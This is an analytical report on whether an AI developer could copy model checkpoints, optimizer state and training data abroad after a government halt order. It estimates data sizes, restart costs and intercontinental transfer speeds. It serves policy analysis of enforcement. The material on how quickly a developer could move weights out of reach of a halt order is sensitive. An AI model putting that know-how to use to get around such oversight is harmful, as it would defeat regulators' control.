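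Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, the successor to Kimi K2, on about 15 trillion further tokens of mixed text and images, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). If no image appeared twice, the image files would take up about 350 TB if a tenth of those tokens were visual, and nearly 1.8 PB if half were. Moonshot AI gives 50% or more as the conventional proportion when developers add images late in training, although it trained K2.5 on text and images together from the start of this stage. In either case the images would take up far more space than the text.

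Audio is smaller. An hour of speech at 64 kilobits per second is 29 MB, so a million hours is 29 TB. A transcript of the same hour is about 12,000 tokens, or 48 KB, 600 times smaller than the recording.

Video is by far the largest kind of data. High-definition video at 5 megabits per second, a typical streaming rate, takes up 2.25 GB an hour, so a million hours come to 2.25 PB. The total depends heavily on how the developer prepares the video. At 0.75 megabits per second, enough for a small picture, a million hours would take up about 0.34 PB. Saving only one small frame per second, at 30 KB each, would reduce that to about 0.1 PB. The project would then have about twenty times less data to copy than with high-definition video, but it could not use the full recordings to train a later model on motion or sound.

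These image, audio and video sizes are calculated from common file formats because leading developers rarely disclose how much of each they hold. Such files could make up most of what has to be copied for a project that trains on video, but they don't matter for one that trains only on text.

### Post-training data

Post-training uses much less data than pretraining. For its largest model, the institute used 330 billion tokens (1.0 to 1.3 TB) in the final round of supervised fine-tuning. Between pretraining and post-training, it ran a stage it calls mid-training on 1.9 trillion tokens of long documents, worked solutions and recordings of models using tools, which add 6 to 8 TB.

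Tasks take up little space, but the answers that models write for them can take up a lot. The institute began its mathematics collection with 250 million problems. If each is about 100 tokens long, the problems occupy 100 GB at four bytes per token. Two existing models wrote solutions totalling 1.2 trillion tokens, and rewriting some of these as study guides and dialogues added another 2.1 trillion. The collection grew to about 13 TB, 130 times the size of the problems. The institute used most of this material in pretraining, but data grow in the same way whenever a developer saves what models write.

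In reinforcement learning, the volume of recorded attempts depends on the number of tasks, the attempts per task and the length of each attempt. A million tasks with 100 attempts each, at 30,000 tokens per attempt, would produce 3 trillion tokens, or 12 TB. If a model learning to use a web browser also saved 100 screenshots of 200 KB per attempt, the screenshots from the same 100 million attempts would fill 2 PB. The training algorithm normally uses an attempt soon after the model makes it and does not need it again. A site abroad could produce new attempts from the tasks, so most of these recordings matter only to a developer who wants to study them or reuse them as examples.

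Software environments are harder to leave out. A coding task often needs its own container image, a packaged copy of the operating system, the libraries and the project files the model works on. If an image averages 2 GB, 50,000 of them take up 100 TB. The real total could be several times smaller, because images for similar tasks share many files and storage software can keep those only once. Tasks that involve searching may also need a copy of the documents to search. The institute's search index, which it used to generate training text, covers 994 million documents. At the average document size of its earlier web collection, their text would take up about 1.5 TB, and the index itself would add to that.

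### Why the reference loads are 1 PB and 5 PB

| What the developer copies | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Unread 30% of a text run of 15.5 trillion tokens | 14–19 TB |
| All the tokenized text for that run | 47–62 TB |
| Extracted text of twelve monthly web crawls | 77 TB |
| Image files for a 15-trillion-token run, one-tenth visual | 350 TB |
| Unfiltered web text, 240 trillion tokens | 0.5–1 PB |
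| Raw pages of twelve monthly web crawls | 1.1 PB |
| Image files for a 15-trillion-token run, half visual | 1.8 PB |
| A million hours of high-definition video | 2.25 PB |

The data in the first two rows are enough to finish a text training run or repeat it with the same data. The others matter for preparing new data abroad or training on images and video. A foreign site could download Common Crawl's pages for free instead of receiving a copy, but it could not do this with a private archive.

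The 1 PB load is about the size of a year of raw web crawls, or of the largest pool of unfiltered text in the table. It would also be enough for a mix of data, such as the tokenized text for a run, the image files for a run that is one-tenth visual, 100 TB of software environments and a few hundred terabytes of low-resolution video.

The 5 PB load represents a developer who keeps several kinds of raw data. A year of web crawls, the images for a half-visual training run and a million hours of high-definition video total about 5.1 PB. Chinese engineers reportedly carried a similar amount of data to Malaysia on hard drives in 2025.

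Training data can be larger than either figure. Common Crawl's whole archive is at least twice the size of the larger one, and five million hours of high-definition video would take up more than 11 PB.

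## What can be left behind, and what is already abroad?

The reference loads include every file, as if all of them crossed the border after an order to halt. The real load could be smaller, because the foreign site may be able to rebuild or buy some of the files and may already hold others if the developer serves customers or runs part of its training there.

### Restarting without the optimizer state

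For a model trained with Adam, the optimizer's two running averages take up 8 of the 14 bytes per parameter in a full checkpoint, so leaving them out would more than halve its size. Papers about checkpoint software say this would not work. In *DataStates-LLM*, Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026) say the optimizer state "cannot be omitted" if a restart is to succeed. Sun and colleagues warn that leaving it out can cause "large spikes or noisy updates" when training resumes. Neither paper tests the claim. The question rarely comes up when a developer is recovering from a crash at its own site, because it already has the file and has no reason to discard it.

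The warning does make sense given how Adam works. Without the saved averages, m and v start again from zero. The small correction for the earliest steps then scales them up to match the newest gradient g, and the first update becomes:

η · g / √(g²) = +η or −η

On the first step after a reset, every parameter moves by the full step size η, however small or unreliable its gradient. In settled training, m averages gradients that partly cancel out. If a parameter's gradients are pure noise and β₁ is 0.9, m is typically √((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)), or about 0.23, times the size of √v, so the parameter moves by about 0.23η, less than a quarter as far as after a reset.

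A warm-up reduces the damage from leaving the optimizer's running averages behind. The software starts with a step size near zero and raises it over hundreds or thousands of steps while the averages rebuild from new gradients, as developers already do at the start of a pretraining run. The old averages would have faded anyway, at a rate that depends on β₂. With β₂ at 0.95, the old state contributes 0.6% of the average after 100 steps. At 0.999, it still contributes 37% after 1,000 steps and takes about 4,600 to fall to 1%, so a developer using that value might want a longer warm-up.

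Experiments mostly support restarting with a warm-up but without the old optimizer state. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) tests this on a model with 405 million parameters. After 300 billion tokens of pretraining, the researchers continued on a different text collection, once with the old optimizer state and once without it, using a warm-up both times. The two runs differed slightly at first, but after another 40 billion tokens their losses (the prediction error that training reduces) were about the same. The paper attributes the remaining difference to chance.

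Mitra (2026), in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, fine-tuned a small GPT-2-style model on a schedule of interruptions like those of a satellite that loses solar power in the Earth's shadow. When the optimizer state was saved, the final perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) was 24.86, the same as without interruptions. Clearing the state at every pause, with a warm-up each time, raised perplexity by 3% to 25.61 when the pauses were short and frequent, and by 1.4% to 25.21 when they were long. A project that moved abroad would reset the state only once, so the increase in perplexity would probably be smaller.

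*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) reports even less damage. The researchers edited a model's weights without changing its output, but updated the matching optimizer state for only half the layers, to imitate a partly missing file. After 2,500 more training steps, perplexity was 0.056 higher than the control run's 23.90.

Some training methods clear the optimizer state on purpose. *SPAM* (2025) presents a version of Adam that resets its momentum to keep training stable when gradients spike. *MISA* (2025) trains a few layers at a time and discards each layer's optimizer state when it moves on. On an 8-billion-parameter model, keeping the state made no significant difference to the fine-tuning loss and made pretraining worse, and the paper has no full explanation for this. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports that periodic resets, combined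 with a different rounding method, improved the final loss of a 1-billion-parameter model whose optimizer state was stored at low precision.

The worst reported outcome of resuming training without the optimizer state was accidental. Kroonen AI's *The Optimizer State Bug*, a blog post from a small company, describes software that reloaded only a model's weights. The loss rose from about 1.1–1.3 to 2.0–2.5, and the model drifted to a worse state over some 500 steps. The learning rate (the step size η) stayed the same throughout, so the run apparently had no warm-up. Nobody seems to have repeated this single case, but it shows why a developer would not simply load the weights and continue training.

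### What a reset costs

The best public account of restarting a larger run comes from Marin, an open project that trained a model with 32 billion parameters. At step 80,000, spikes in the loss became unmanageable. The team rebuilt part of the optimizer state from the last good checkpoint, which steadied training for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. The team then stopped them by changing the design of the model's attention layers. It loaded the old weights into the new design, raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps, and regained the lost progress after about 10 billion tokens.

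Marin says in a separate report that it kept the optimizer state and only warmed up the learning rate again, so this is evidence about the time lost to a warm-up, not the effect of losing the state. The run lasted 192,000 steps, so 1,000 steps were about 0.5% of it. In a 90-day run, the same share would be 11 hours. The model still learns during a warm-up, so the real loss should be smaller, unless the reset causes lasting damage.

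Changing machines can also take little work. Marin moved the same run from one type of Google's TPU chips to another partway through. According to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), this took only a slight adjustment to the software.

A developer who left out the averages but kept the 32-bit master copy of the weights would send 11 TB instead of 34 TB for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, and 40 TB instead of 120 TB for a 10-trillion-parameter one, not counting the 16-bit working copy. The master copy is easy to lose by mistake because some software stores it in the same file as the averages. Maurya and colleagues list 13 GB of weights and 82 GB of optimizer files for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the optimizer files would be that large only if they included the master copy. Without those files, training would have to restart from the 16-bit weights, each rounded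 by up to 0.4%, which would add another small disturbance.

For the 2.8-trillion-parameter model, leaving out the optimizer's averages saves time only on a link slower than about 4.5 Gbps. At that speed, the 22 TB of averages take 11 hours to send, as long as the warm-up that would replace them. Officials would gain little by blocking only the optimizer state, because a project that got its weights out without it would probably be delayed by less than a day.

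The main doubt is whether the results hold at larger scale, because the direct comparisons used models with 405 million to 8 billion parameters and a trillion-parameter model might react worse. If it did, the developer would see the loss rise within hours and could restart from the same weights with a longer warm-up.

Post-training usually starts with a fresh optimizer. Developers of open models rarely release the optimizer state, as *Simple and Scalable Strategies* notes, so people who post-train a downloaded model usually have to start without it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It almost certainly did so without Moonshot AI's optimizer state, which suggests that post-training with a fresh optimizer works for models of around a trillion parameters.

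### Data the foreign site can get for itself

Before the final phase of its training run, Marin's model had trained on 5.4 trillion tokens. About 97% of them came from Nemotron-CC, a public collection of filtered and partly rewritten web pages, and the rest from public collections of code and mathematics. A team in another country could download all of it. The finished model averaged 65.2 on 19 tests, compared with 65.1 for Google's Gemma 3 27B and 68.1 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B. On a set of hard mathematics problems, it scored only 15, against 26 for Gemma and 36 for Qwen. Public data seems to be enough for a respectable mid-sized model, though a frontier developer would have much more to replace.

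| Data | Can the foreign site replace it? | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Public web crawls and published datasets | Yes | A download |
| Filtered text made from public pages | Yes, with the filtering code | Processor time |
| Text written by models | Yes, with the prompts and a suitable model | GPU time |
| Commercial web archives | Usually | A new purchase |
| Licensed books, news and images | Only if the owner agrees | A contract that covers the new site |
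| Examples and ratings from hired experts | Not quickly | Months of paid work |
| Customers' conversations and ratings | No | They exist only in the developer's systems |

Some replaceable data would still be slow to replace. The Abu Dhabi institute's mathematics collection includes 3.3 trillion tokens of model-written text. Assuming a server with eight GPUs writes 10,000 tokens per second, 1,000 servers would need almost four days to regenerate them. Copying the finished collection would probably be quicker, since it is only 4.46 TB compressed.

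Most of the data that a site cannot replace take up little space. A billion customer conversations of 2,000 tokens each would take up 8 TB at four bytes per token, and expert-written examples would take up far less. The main exception is private image and video collections. They can reach petabytes, and a developer may be unable to collect them again if the websites they came from have since changed or blocked its software.

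A foreign site that resumes a run does not need exactly the same data in the same order. Marin changed its data mixture and its shuffling method at step 160,000, added another collection of code at about step 174,000, and trained the model successfully to the end. If the developer did want to avoid repeating text, it would need very little information to do so. Marin's original software worked out the reading order from a formula instead of storing a list:

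p(x) = (a · x + b) mod N

Here x is a position in the training run, N is the number of blocks of text, and a and b are fixed integers. Marin later replaced this formula, which could put similar texts close together, with a better one.

### Weights on foreign servers

An order to halt cannot keep an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 inside a country, because anyone may already have downloaded it. There is already a copy of a closed model abroad if its developer or a cloud partner runs it in a foreign data center, because chips have to load the weights to answer customers' requests.

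Amazon, Microsoft and Google publish lists of the regions where customers can use the models they host. Since 2023 the lists have included European and Asian regions for versions of Claude or GPT. A listed region does not always hold the weights, because some services accept a request in one region and process it in another. The lists also generally omit the precision of closed models, so a foreign copy could take anywhere from half a byte to two bytes per parameter.

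A developer may also have no access to a copy of its model abroad. In 2024, Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for hosting other companies' models, described a separate account for each developer in every region, which Amazon ran and the developer could not access. Under such an arrangement, the developer could not use Amazon's copy to continue its project, and an order addressed only to the developer would not remove that copy.

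Encryption protects the stored files, but a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model. If the developer holds the keys at home, its government can order it to stop releasing them, which would prevent new servers from running the model. Servers that had already loaded the weights could keep running until someone shut them down. If the cloud company holds the keys, the government needs that company's cooperation, possibly through the courts of another country.

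These copies are of finished models, so they would not include the newer model that the order was meant to stop.

It is becoming harder to assume that an unreleased model stays in its home country, at least during reinforcement learning. In that stage, a training cluster updates the weights while other computers run the current model to attempt tasks. Those computers need the new weights regularly but don't have to be near the training cluster. Cursor reports that it uploaded new weights to shared cloud storage at every training step, and that clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them. The unfinished model was therefore in at least two regions throughout that stage. Cursor also sent weights between regions to test the model during training.

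Companies now sell this as a service. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* says that the company used its system for Composer 2 and quotes a description of the run as spread over three or four clusters around the world. Baseten's *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts* claims that the company can update large open models on independent clusters worldwide in under 40 seconds.

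Pretraining, by contrast, is a single tightly coupled job with no separate computers waiting for new weights, as Fireworks AI explains. Backups and test copies may still go abroad, but training itself doesn't require sending out copies regularly. If an order arrives during pretraining, the newest weights are therefore more likely to be in only one country.

### Copies made in advance

Large companies often keep backups of important files at a second site in case of fire or equipment failure, and cloud storage can copy each new file to another region automatically. A developer that copied its checkpoints to a region in another country would have most of its files abroad before any order, and would then need to send only what had changed since the last copy.

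Each update in reinforcement learning changes very few of a model's weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model before and after each update. Only 0.6 to 0.7% of the 16-bit weights had changed, because most adjustments were too small to survive rounding. In models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, at least 98% of the weights stayed the same.

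Hu and colleagues' system, like Peng and colleagues' method for shrinking checkpoints, adds only the changed values to an earlier full copy, but it lists the changed positions instead of marking every parameter. If a position takes four bytes and a value two, an update that changes 0.6% of the weights takes 0.036 bytes per model parameter, about 55 times less than the 2 bytes in a full 16-bit copy. Hu and colleagues report updates 32 to 54 times smaller than a full copy before compression and about 60 to 101 times smaller after it. The receiving computer can rebuild the weights exactly.

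In Fireworks AI's example of a working system, a full checkpoint is 1,024 GiB (1.1 TB) and the average update is 20.3 GiB (22 GB), about 2% of that. According to Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket*, the checkpoint is a trillion-parameter model at 8-bit precision. At 10 Gbps, the full checkpoint would take about 15 minutes to send and the update 17 seconds. Over 50 training steps, the system sent about 94% less data than if it had sent a full copy each time. The saving is less than 98% because the system periodically sends a new full copy, and two full copies plus 48 updates would give almost exactly the reported figure. Fireworks AI sells the service, but Hu and colleagues' measurements of similar models make its numbers plausible.

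Ordinary long-distance connections can carry these updates. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a live test over the public internet. *RL over Commodity Networks* (2026) presents a system for slow links, where copying even an 8-billion-parameter model in full can take more than 100 seconds.

The savings shrink as the last copy gets older. A list of changes with six bytes per entry is as large as the full set of 16-bit weights once a third of them have changed. If each update changed a random 0.6% of the weights, the list would reach that size after about 67 updates. In practice it would take longer, because the same weights tend to change repeatedly. By the tenth update in Hu and colleagues' test, about three-quarters of the changed positions had changed before.

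The same method cannot shrink a full checkpoint. Hu and colleagues found that more than 99% of the 32-bit master weights changed at every update, and the optimizer's averages also change at every step. *LayerCheck* (2026) offers a partial workaround for post-training. Like Sun and colleagues' method, it assembles a checkpoint from layers saved at different times, and it saves the fastest-changing layers most often. The result is close to the latest state but not identical to it.

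A developer in the middle of pretraining would probably have to send the full checkpoint each time, but the bandwidth needed is manageable. Sending one checkpoint a day, without the working copy of the weights, would take an average of about 3 Gbps for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model trained with Adam, and 11 Gbps for a 10-trillion-parameter one. The training text does not change once the developer has prepared it, so it needs to be sent only once. If a developer already keeps a daily copy abroad, the foreign site would be no more than about a day of training behind, plus the time the last copy took to arrive, even if an order took effect immediately.

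## How long does the copy take over a network?

A developer without a recent copy abroad has to send a whole load, which takes the following times at four sustained speeds.

| Load | 1 Gbps | 10 Gbps | 100 Gbps | 400 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 TB (compact weights) | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes | 2 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 39 TB (checkpoint, 2.8 trillion parameters) | 3.6 days | 8.7 hours | 52 minutes | 13 minutes |
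| 140 TB (checkpoint, 10 trillion parameters) | 13 days | 31 hours | 3.1 hours | 47 minutes |
| 1 PB (data archive) | 93 days | 9.3 days | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 5 PB (larger data archive) | 463 days | 46 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours |

A link that averages 1 Gbps carries about 76 TB in a week, enough for the smaller checkpoint but not the larger one. At 10 Gbps it carries about 760 TB, enough for either checkpoint and all the tokenized text for a run. At 100 Gbps it carries 7.6 PB, more than the largest load. A one-week notice period is therefore long enough to copy the compact weights at any of these speeds, but copying the archives in that time requires a fast link.

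Some measured transfers have come within a few percent of their limit, while others have reached only a tenth of the link's rated speed.

### Two petabyte transfers compared

In 2018, SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California and Zettar, a software company, sent 1 PB around a 5,000-mile loop of ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network. The transfer took 29 hours with encryption and integrity checks, an average of about 77 Gbps, and was five hours faster than the previous year's record (Bashor, 2018, *Record-setting transfer of 1 petabyte of data*). The link could carry 100 Gbps, but the team had capped its storage clusters at 80 Gbps, so the transfer ran at about 96% of that cap.

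The conditions were favourable because the team reserved the bandwidth in advance, used simulated files and had both storage clusters in one room, where the same people could adjust both ends. But a later test supports the result. *Performance Evaluation of RED-ONION* (Takahashi, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 ESnet evaluation in which Zettar's software moved 1 PB in 28 hours and 45 minutes, also at about 77 Gbps.

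In 2022, three other Department of Energy laboratories needed 77 days to copy a climate archive over the same network (Lacinski, Liming and colleagues, 2024, *Automated, Reliable, and Efficient Continental-Scale Replication*). Lawrence Livermore in California had to send the whole archive of 8.2 PB (7.3 PB in the paper, which counts in powers of two) to both Argonne in Illinois and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. All three laboratories had connections of at least 100 Gbps, and sending the two copies at 100 Gbps would have taken about two weeks.

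Livermore's storage system could supply files at only about 1.5 GB per second, or 13 Gbps, so reading the archive once would take at least 58 days. To avoid reading it twice, the team sent each file to one of the other two laboratories, which passed it on to the third at up to 7.5 GB per second.

Ordinary problems took up the remaining 19 days. Argonne and Oak Ridge occasionally shut down their storage for maintenance. Some files at Livermore had the wrong permissions, and an attempt to speed up its storage system made the system unstable. The transfer software recorded 4,086 faults and recovered from most by trying again.

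Each laboratory received data at an average of about 10 Gbps over the 77 days, an eighth of the speed of the SLAC transfer. The larger reference archive would take 6 days to copy at SLAC's speed and 47 days at Livermore's. A developer that keeps old web crawls on slow, cheap storage could be limited to a speed like Livermore's.

Storage probably won't limit how fast checkpoints can be copied over a 100 Gbps link, because AI training needs fast storage. The clusters in Lockwood's survey wrote checkpoints at 50 to 200 GB per second, or 400 to 1,600 Gbps. If they can read at similar speeds, their storage could supply data 4 to 16 times as fast as the link could carry it.

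US laboratories set a target for routine transfers that falls between these two cases, at 1 PB a week. Dart, Allcock and colleagues (2021), in *The Petascale DTN Project*, calculate that this takes about 13 Gbps and say that the project aimed for 15 Gbps to leave some room. The laboratories were exceeding the target by the end of 2017, according to *ESnet's Petascale DTN project speeds up data transfers between leading HPC centers* (2017), an article from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Oak Ridge said that an upgrade had cut the time it needed to send 1 PB to another site from just over a week to about 48 hours, or 46 Gbps.

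The Berkeley laboratory's computing center took two months to add eight data transfer nodes (servers set aside for long-distance copying), which tripled its total. A developer that has never sent petabytes abroad might need similar upgrades, though its engineers would probably give the work a higher priority.

### Storage at each end

A server at the source reads a file from storage, encrypts it, cuts it into packets and sends them. A server at the destination puts the packets back in order, decrypts them and writes the file to its own storage.

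Fang, Stitt and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Data Movement*, compare two ways of organising this work. Let D be the amount of data, and let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the speeds of reading it, sending it and writing it. A project that finishes each step before starting the next takes:

T = D/r₁ + D/r₂ + D/r₃

A project that overlaps the steps takes:

T = D / min(r₁, r₂, r₃) + t₀

Here t₀ is the short time needed to get the first data through and the last data out. If all three steps run at 100 Gbps, 1 PB takes 67 hours by the first method and just over 22 hours by the second. If the source can read at only 12 Gbps, 1 PB takes almost eight days even with overlapping, and a faster network would not help. Fang works for Zettar, which sells transfer software, so he has a commercial reason to say that the network is rarely the problem. However, tests by other groups suggest the same.

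In November 2024, Takahashi and colleagues sent a 1 TB file from Atlanta to Tokyo using three methods of reading and writing it, with the same 100 Gbps line and storage hardware each time. The operating system's ordinary method, which collects data in memory before writing it to disk, ran at 12 Gbps. Bypassing that memory but handling one request at a time gave 36 Gbps, and keeping many requests in progress at once gave 90 Gbps. The 90 Gbps result is close to a best case, because it comes from the fastest of three runs and the researchers had turned encryption off.

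US particle physics centers found a similar pattern in February 2026, when they adjusted the network settings of their transfer servers. *WLCG Mini-Capability Challenge* (Melo, Gamboa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the University of Nebraska's file transfers sped up from 60 to 90 Gbps. At the University of California, San Diego, the same changes raised the speed in a test of the network alone from 20 to 90 Gbps, but real file transfers ran no faster because the storage could not keep up. At Vanderbilt University, where the servers had 25 Gbps network cards, the changes slowed transfers.

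### Distance and lost packets

Most transfer software has to wait for replies, which take time to cross an ocean. TCP, which carries most internet traffic, limits how much data a sender can send before the receiver confirms that some of it has arrived. To keep a link full, that limit must be at least the bandwidth-delay product, which is the link's speed multiplied by the time a signal takes to travel there and back.

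Takahashi and colleagues measured a round trip of about 150 milliseconds between Atlanta and Tokyo. On their 100 Gbps line, the bandwidth-delay product was:

100 billion bits per second × 0.15 seconds = 15 billion bits = 1.875 GB

The sender must therefore have almost 2 GB in transit at any moment. Linux, the operating system on most servers, allows only a few megabytes per connection by default. With a limit of 4 MB, one connection could send 4 MB every 0.15 seconds, or about 0.2 Gbps. Copying a 39 TB checkpoint over the same link would then take 17 days instead of 52 minutes.

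Engineers have long known how to correct this by raising the limit and opening many connections at once. Takahashi and colleagues did both. They also cite tests in which a single connection on a recent version of Linux sustained 40 to 50 Gbps over round trips of up to 104 milliseconds. Distance therefore seriously slows the copy only for a developer that relies on default settings, and a company that trains frontier models is unlikely to keep those settings for long.

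Lost packets are harder to deal with. When a router receives more data than it can pass on, it discards some packets. Older versions of TCP treat every loss as a sign of congestion and halve their speed, then build it up again by a small amount per round trip. A standard approximation for a single connection of this kind is:

speed ≈ 1.22 × packet size ÷ (round-trip time × √p)

Here p is the fraction of packets lost. With 9,000-byte packets and a round trip of 150 milliseconds, losing one packet in a million limits the connection to about 0.6 Gbps. Reaching 100 Gbps would require no more than one loss in about 29 billion packets, or one every six hours. At the same loss rate, a round trip of 5 milliseconds would allow 30 times the speed. Newer versions of TCP slow down less after a loss, and spreading the data over hundreds of connections limits the slowdown because each loss slows only one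 of them.

Mismatched equipment can also cause packet loss. Dart and colleagues explain that when a server with a fast network card sends to one with a slower card, the router in front of the slower one drops packets unless it has enough memory to hold the excess. Takahashi and colleagues report that losses were essentially zero on the dedicated line they used.

Copying over long distances also takes more computing power. In *Benchmarking XRootD-HTTPS on 400Gbps Links with Variable Latencies*, Arora, Davila and colleagues (2025) connected two servers in San Diego through real long-distance loops with round trips of 5 to 120 milliseconds. They kept the files in memory so that disks would not affect the result. One instance of the transfer software could not reach 100 Gbps, but four instances sharing 64 processor cores could, even on the longest loop.

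To reach 200 Gbps, the researchers had to reserve twice that capacity on the path, because speeds fell as traffic approached the limit. They never got more than about 260 Gbps from one server, so a developer using this software would need at least two servers at each end to fill a 400 Gbps link.

### Small files, encryption and checksums

A transfer slows down if the software waits for a reply after each file. At 300 KB per photograph, 1 PB of images is 3.3 billion files. Sending them one at a time, with a wait of 150 milliseconds after each, would add 16 years of waiting. Sending 10,000 at once would cut that to 14 hours. Developers can avoid most of this waiting by packing small files into larger ones, which also makes the data faster to read during training. Checkpoints are less of a problem because their files are usually large.

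Keeping track of the files takes time too. The climate archive had 29 million files, and Livermore's storage system could hang when the transfer software requested too many details at once. After some failed transfers, Lacinski and colleagues found that resending everything was quicker than working out which files were missing.

Encryption uses processor time but adds almost nothing to the amount of data. The SLAC transfer ran close to its cap with encryption on. Fang and colleagues report a fully encrypted transfer at about 84 Gbps over a pharmaceutical company's 100 Gbps transcontinental link. Older copying tools are much slower for other reasons. Dart and colleagues rejected rsync, which many researchers have used for years, because it runs in a single thread on a single server.

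A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents. If the source and destination calculate the same number, the file almost certainly arrived intact. Dart and colleagues recommend checksums for any large transfer, but note that they make every transfer a computing job as well. Software can calculate them as the data pass through, which adds little time. If the software checks files only after writing them, the destination has to read everything again, which would add 28 hours for 5 PB at 50 GB per second.

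### Shared links and routes

Transfers also compete with other traffic. The SLAC test accounted for a third of all traffic on ESnet while it ran, which is why the team reserved capacity and kept it separate from the network's normal work. (A flow that large is also easy for a network operator to see.)

The route between two sites can be slower than either site's own connection. Melo and colleagues describe a transfer between a US physics center and Prague, which both had 400 Gbps connections. ESnet's equipment sent the traffic by the shortest path, which included a single 100 Gbps link across the Atlantic. ESnet fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. A developer's first large transfer to a new site could run into a similar fault, and the developer would depend on the network operator to correct it.

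Submarine cables also break. GÉANT, which runs Europe's shared research network, reports in *Multi-path data transfer experiment at SC24 showcases interwoven fabric* that cable cuts in the Red Sea forced the organisers of a 2024 test to move traffic from a Marseille–Singapore link to a London–Singapore one. The London link had room only because KAUST, a Saudi university, provided backup capacity for the link's regular traffic.

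### Tests between countries, 2024–2026

Most recent records come from the annual supercomputing conferences in the United States, where research networks lend capacity for demonstrations. The best-known earlier result on a long ocean route was Zettar's 68 Gbps between Chicago and Singapore, which won a competition announced by NSCC Singapore (2019).

In November 2024, Japanese researchers used ten 100 Gbps lines at once between Tokyo and Atlanta. They aimed for a peak of 800 Gbps but reached 466, apparently because the lines interfered with one another, according to the *Activity Report at SC24* by NICT, the Japanese communications research institute that hosted the experiment. GÉANT, which also took part, describes the peak as just short of 800 Gbps. NICT's account seems more reliable because it gives an exact figure and reports that the experiment missed its target.

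The software came from Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII). NII's *MMCFTP's Data Transfer Experiment Using Ten 100 Gbps Lines* reports that the software's earlier tests sent data from one server's memory to another's. Disk speed therefore did not limit those results.

A year later, at the conference in St. Louis, researchers reached more than 400 Gbps between the exhibition hall and several sites abroad, according to *After the Storm* (Mambretti, 2026). Mambretti describes the highest flows as bursts, so they do not show that the links could sustain this speed for hours. KAUST had planned a harder test for the same event, sending files from disk to disk at close to 400 Gbps, partly over two submarine cables, according to the conference's own material (SC25, 2025). Mambretti gives no separate result for that test.

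The fastest cross-border transfer of 2025 was over land. Canadian physicists sent data from British Columbia to St. Louis at a peak of 1.15 terabits per second (1,150 Gbps), using four servers to send and three to receive, according to GÉANT's *Canadian Particle Physics team achieves first terabit-per-second data transfer*. Their target the year before was 400 Gbps. The route crossed several networks, and the team lists coordination between the network operators among its main achievements.

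At the same event, a Massachusetts computing center sent data from ordinary disk servers at a sustained 700 Gbps, according to MGHPCC's *NET2 and NESE Debut at SC25 Network Research Exhibition*. That route was within the United States, and the center had to tune 38 servers for it.

| Date | Route | Speed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5,000-mile loop in the US | 77 Gbps for 29 hours | Encrypted, reserved capacity |
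| 2019 | Chicago–Singapore | 68 Gbps | Competition |
| 2022 | California to Illinois and Tennessee | About 10 Gbps for 77 days | Slow storage at the source |
| November 2024 | Atlanta–Tokyo | 90 Gbps for 1 TB | Disk to disk, not encrypted |
| November 2024 | Tokyo–Atlanta, ten lines | 466 Gbps, peak | Demonstration network |
| November 2025 | British Columbia–St. Louis | 1,150 Gbps, peak | Demonstration network |
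| November 2025 | Massachusetts–St. Louis | 700 Gbps, sustained | 38 disk servers |

The total capacity of the world's research networks is larger still. In a 2024 trial, the centers that process data from CERN's Large Hadron Collider reached 2.5 terabits per second for about nine hours, according to ISGC's *Networking at the WLCG* (2024). That figure is the sum of transfers between many sites, so a single project could not expect to reach it between two sites. The trial also fell short of its goal of 48 hours at full speed, according to CERN's *DC24 Retrospective* (2024).

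China has published a comparable result for a domestic route. Tom's Hardware's *China switches on CENI research network with 72TB transfer test across 1000km* cites state media reports of 72 TB sent in 1.6 hours, which is about 100 Gbps. The reports' estimate of nearly two years for the same transfer over the ordinary internet assumes a speed of about 9 Mbps, which is slow even for a home connection.

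The measurements suggest that a well-prepared developer with a 100 Gbps link could sustain 70 to 90 Gbps between continents. At that speed, the 2.8-trillion-parameter checkpoint would take 58 to 74 minutes and 5 PB would take about five to seven days. Fang and colleagues similarly say that the data a Chinese AI company moved in 2025 could have crossed a 100 Gbps link in under a week. This appears to be the case in which engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives. A developer whose storage or servers are not ready would more likely get 10 to 15 Gbps. The checkpoint would still take less than nine hours, but 5 PB would take a month or more, so moving it on drives would be faster.

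Evidence for speeds above 100 Gbps between continents is weaker and consists mostly of short peaks on borrowed networks. The 400 Gbps column in the first table is therefore best read as what a very large company might achieve on its own links.

### What a company can buy

A commercial developer cannot normally use research networks for its own business. Its quickest option is usually a cloud company where its account already covers data centers abroad. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run private networks between their regions, so a customer can copy files from one region to another without ordering a circuit. In 2025, Amazon generally let a large virtual machine send data out of its region at half the machine's network speed. A 200 Gbps machine could send 100 Gbps, and a customer could run several of them. Cloud companies do not usually guarantee a speed between regions, and a new customer may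 have to ask for higher account limits. Cursor uses shared cloud storage to send model weights between the United States and Europe.

A developer with its own data center can rent a dedicated port into a cloud company's network. Amazon already offered ports at 1, 10 and 100 Gbps when it added 400 Gbps at selected sites in 2024. Approving a port typically takes days, but the developer also needs a fibre connection from its building to the port.

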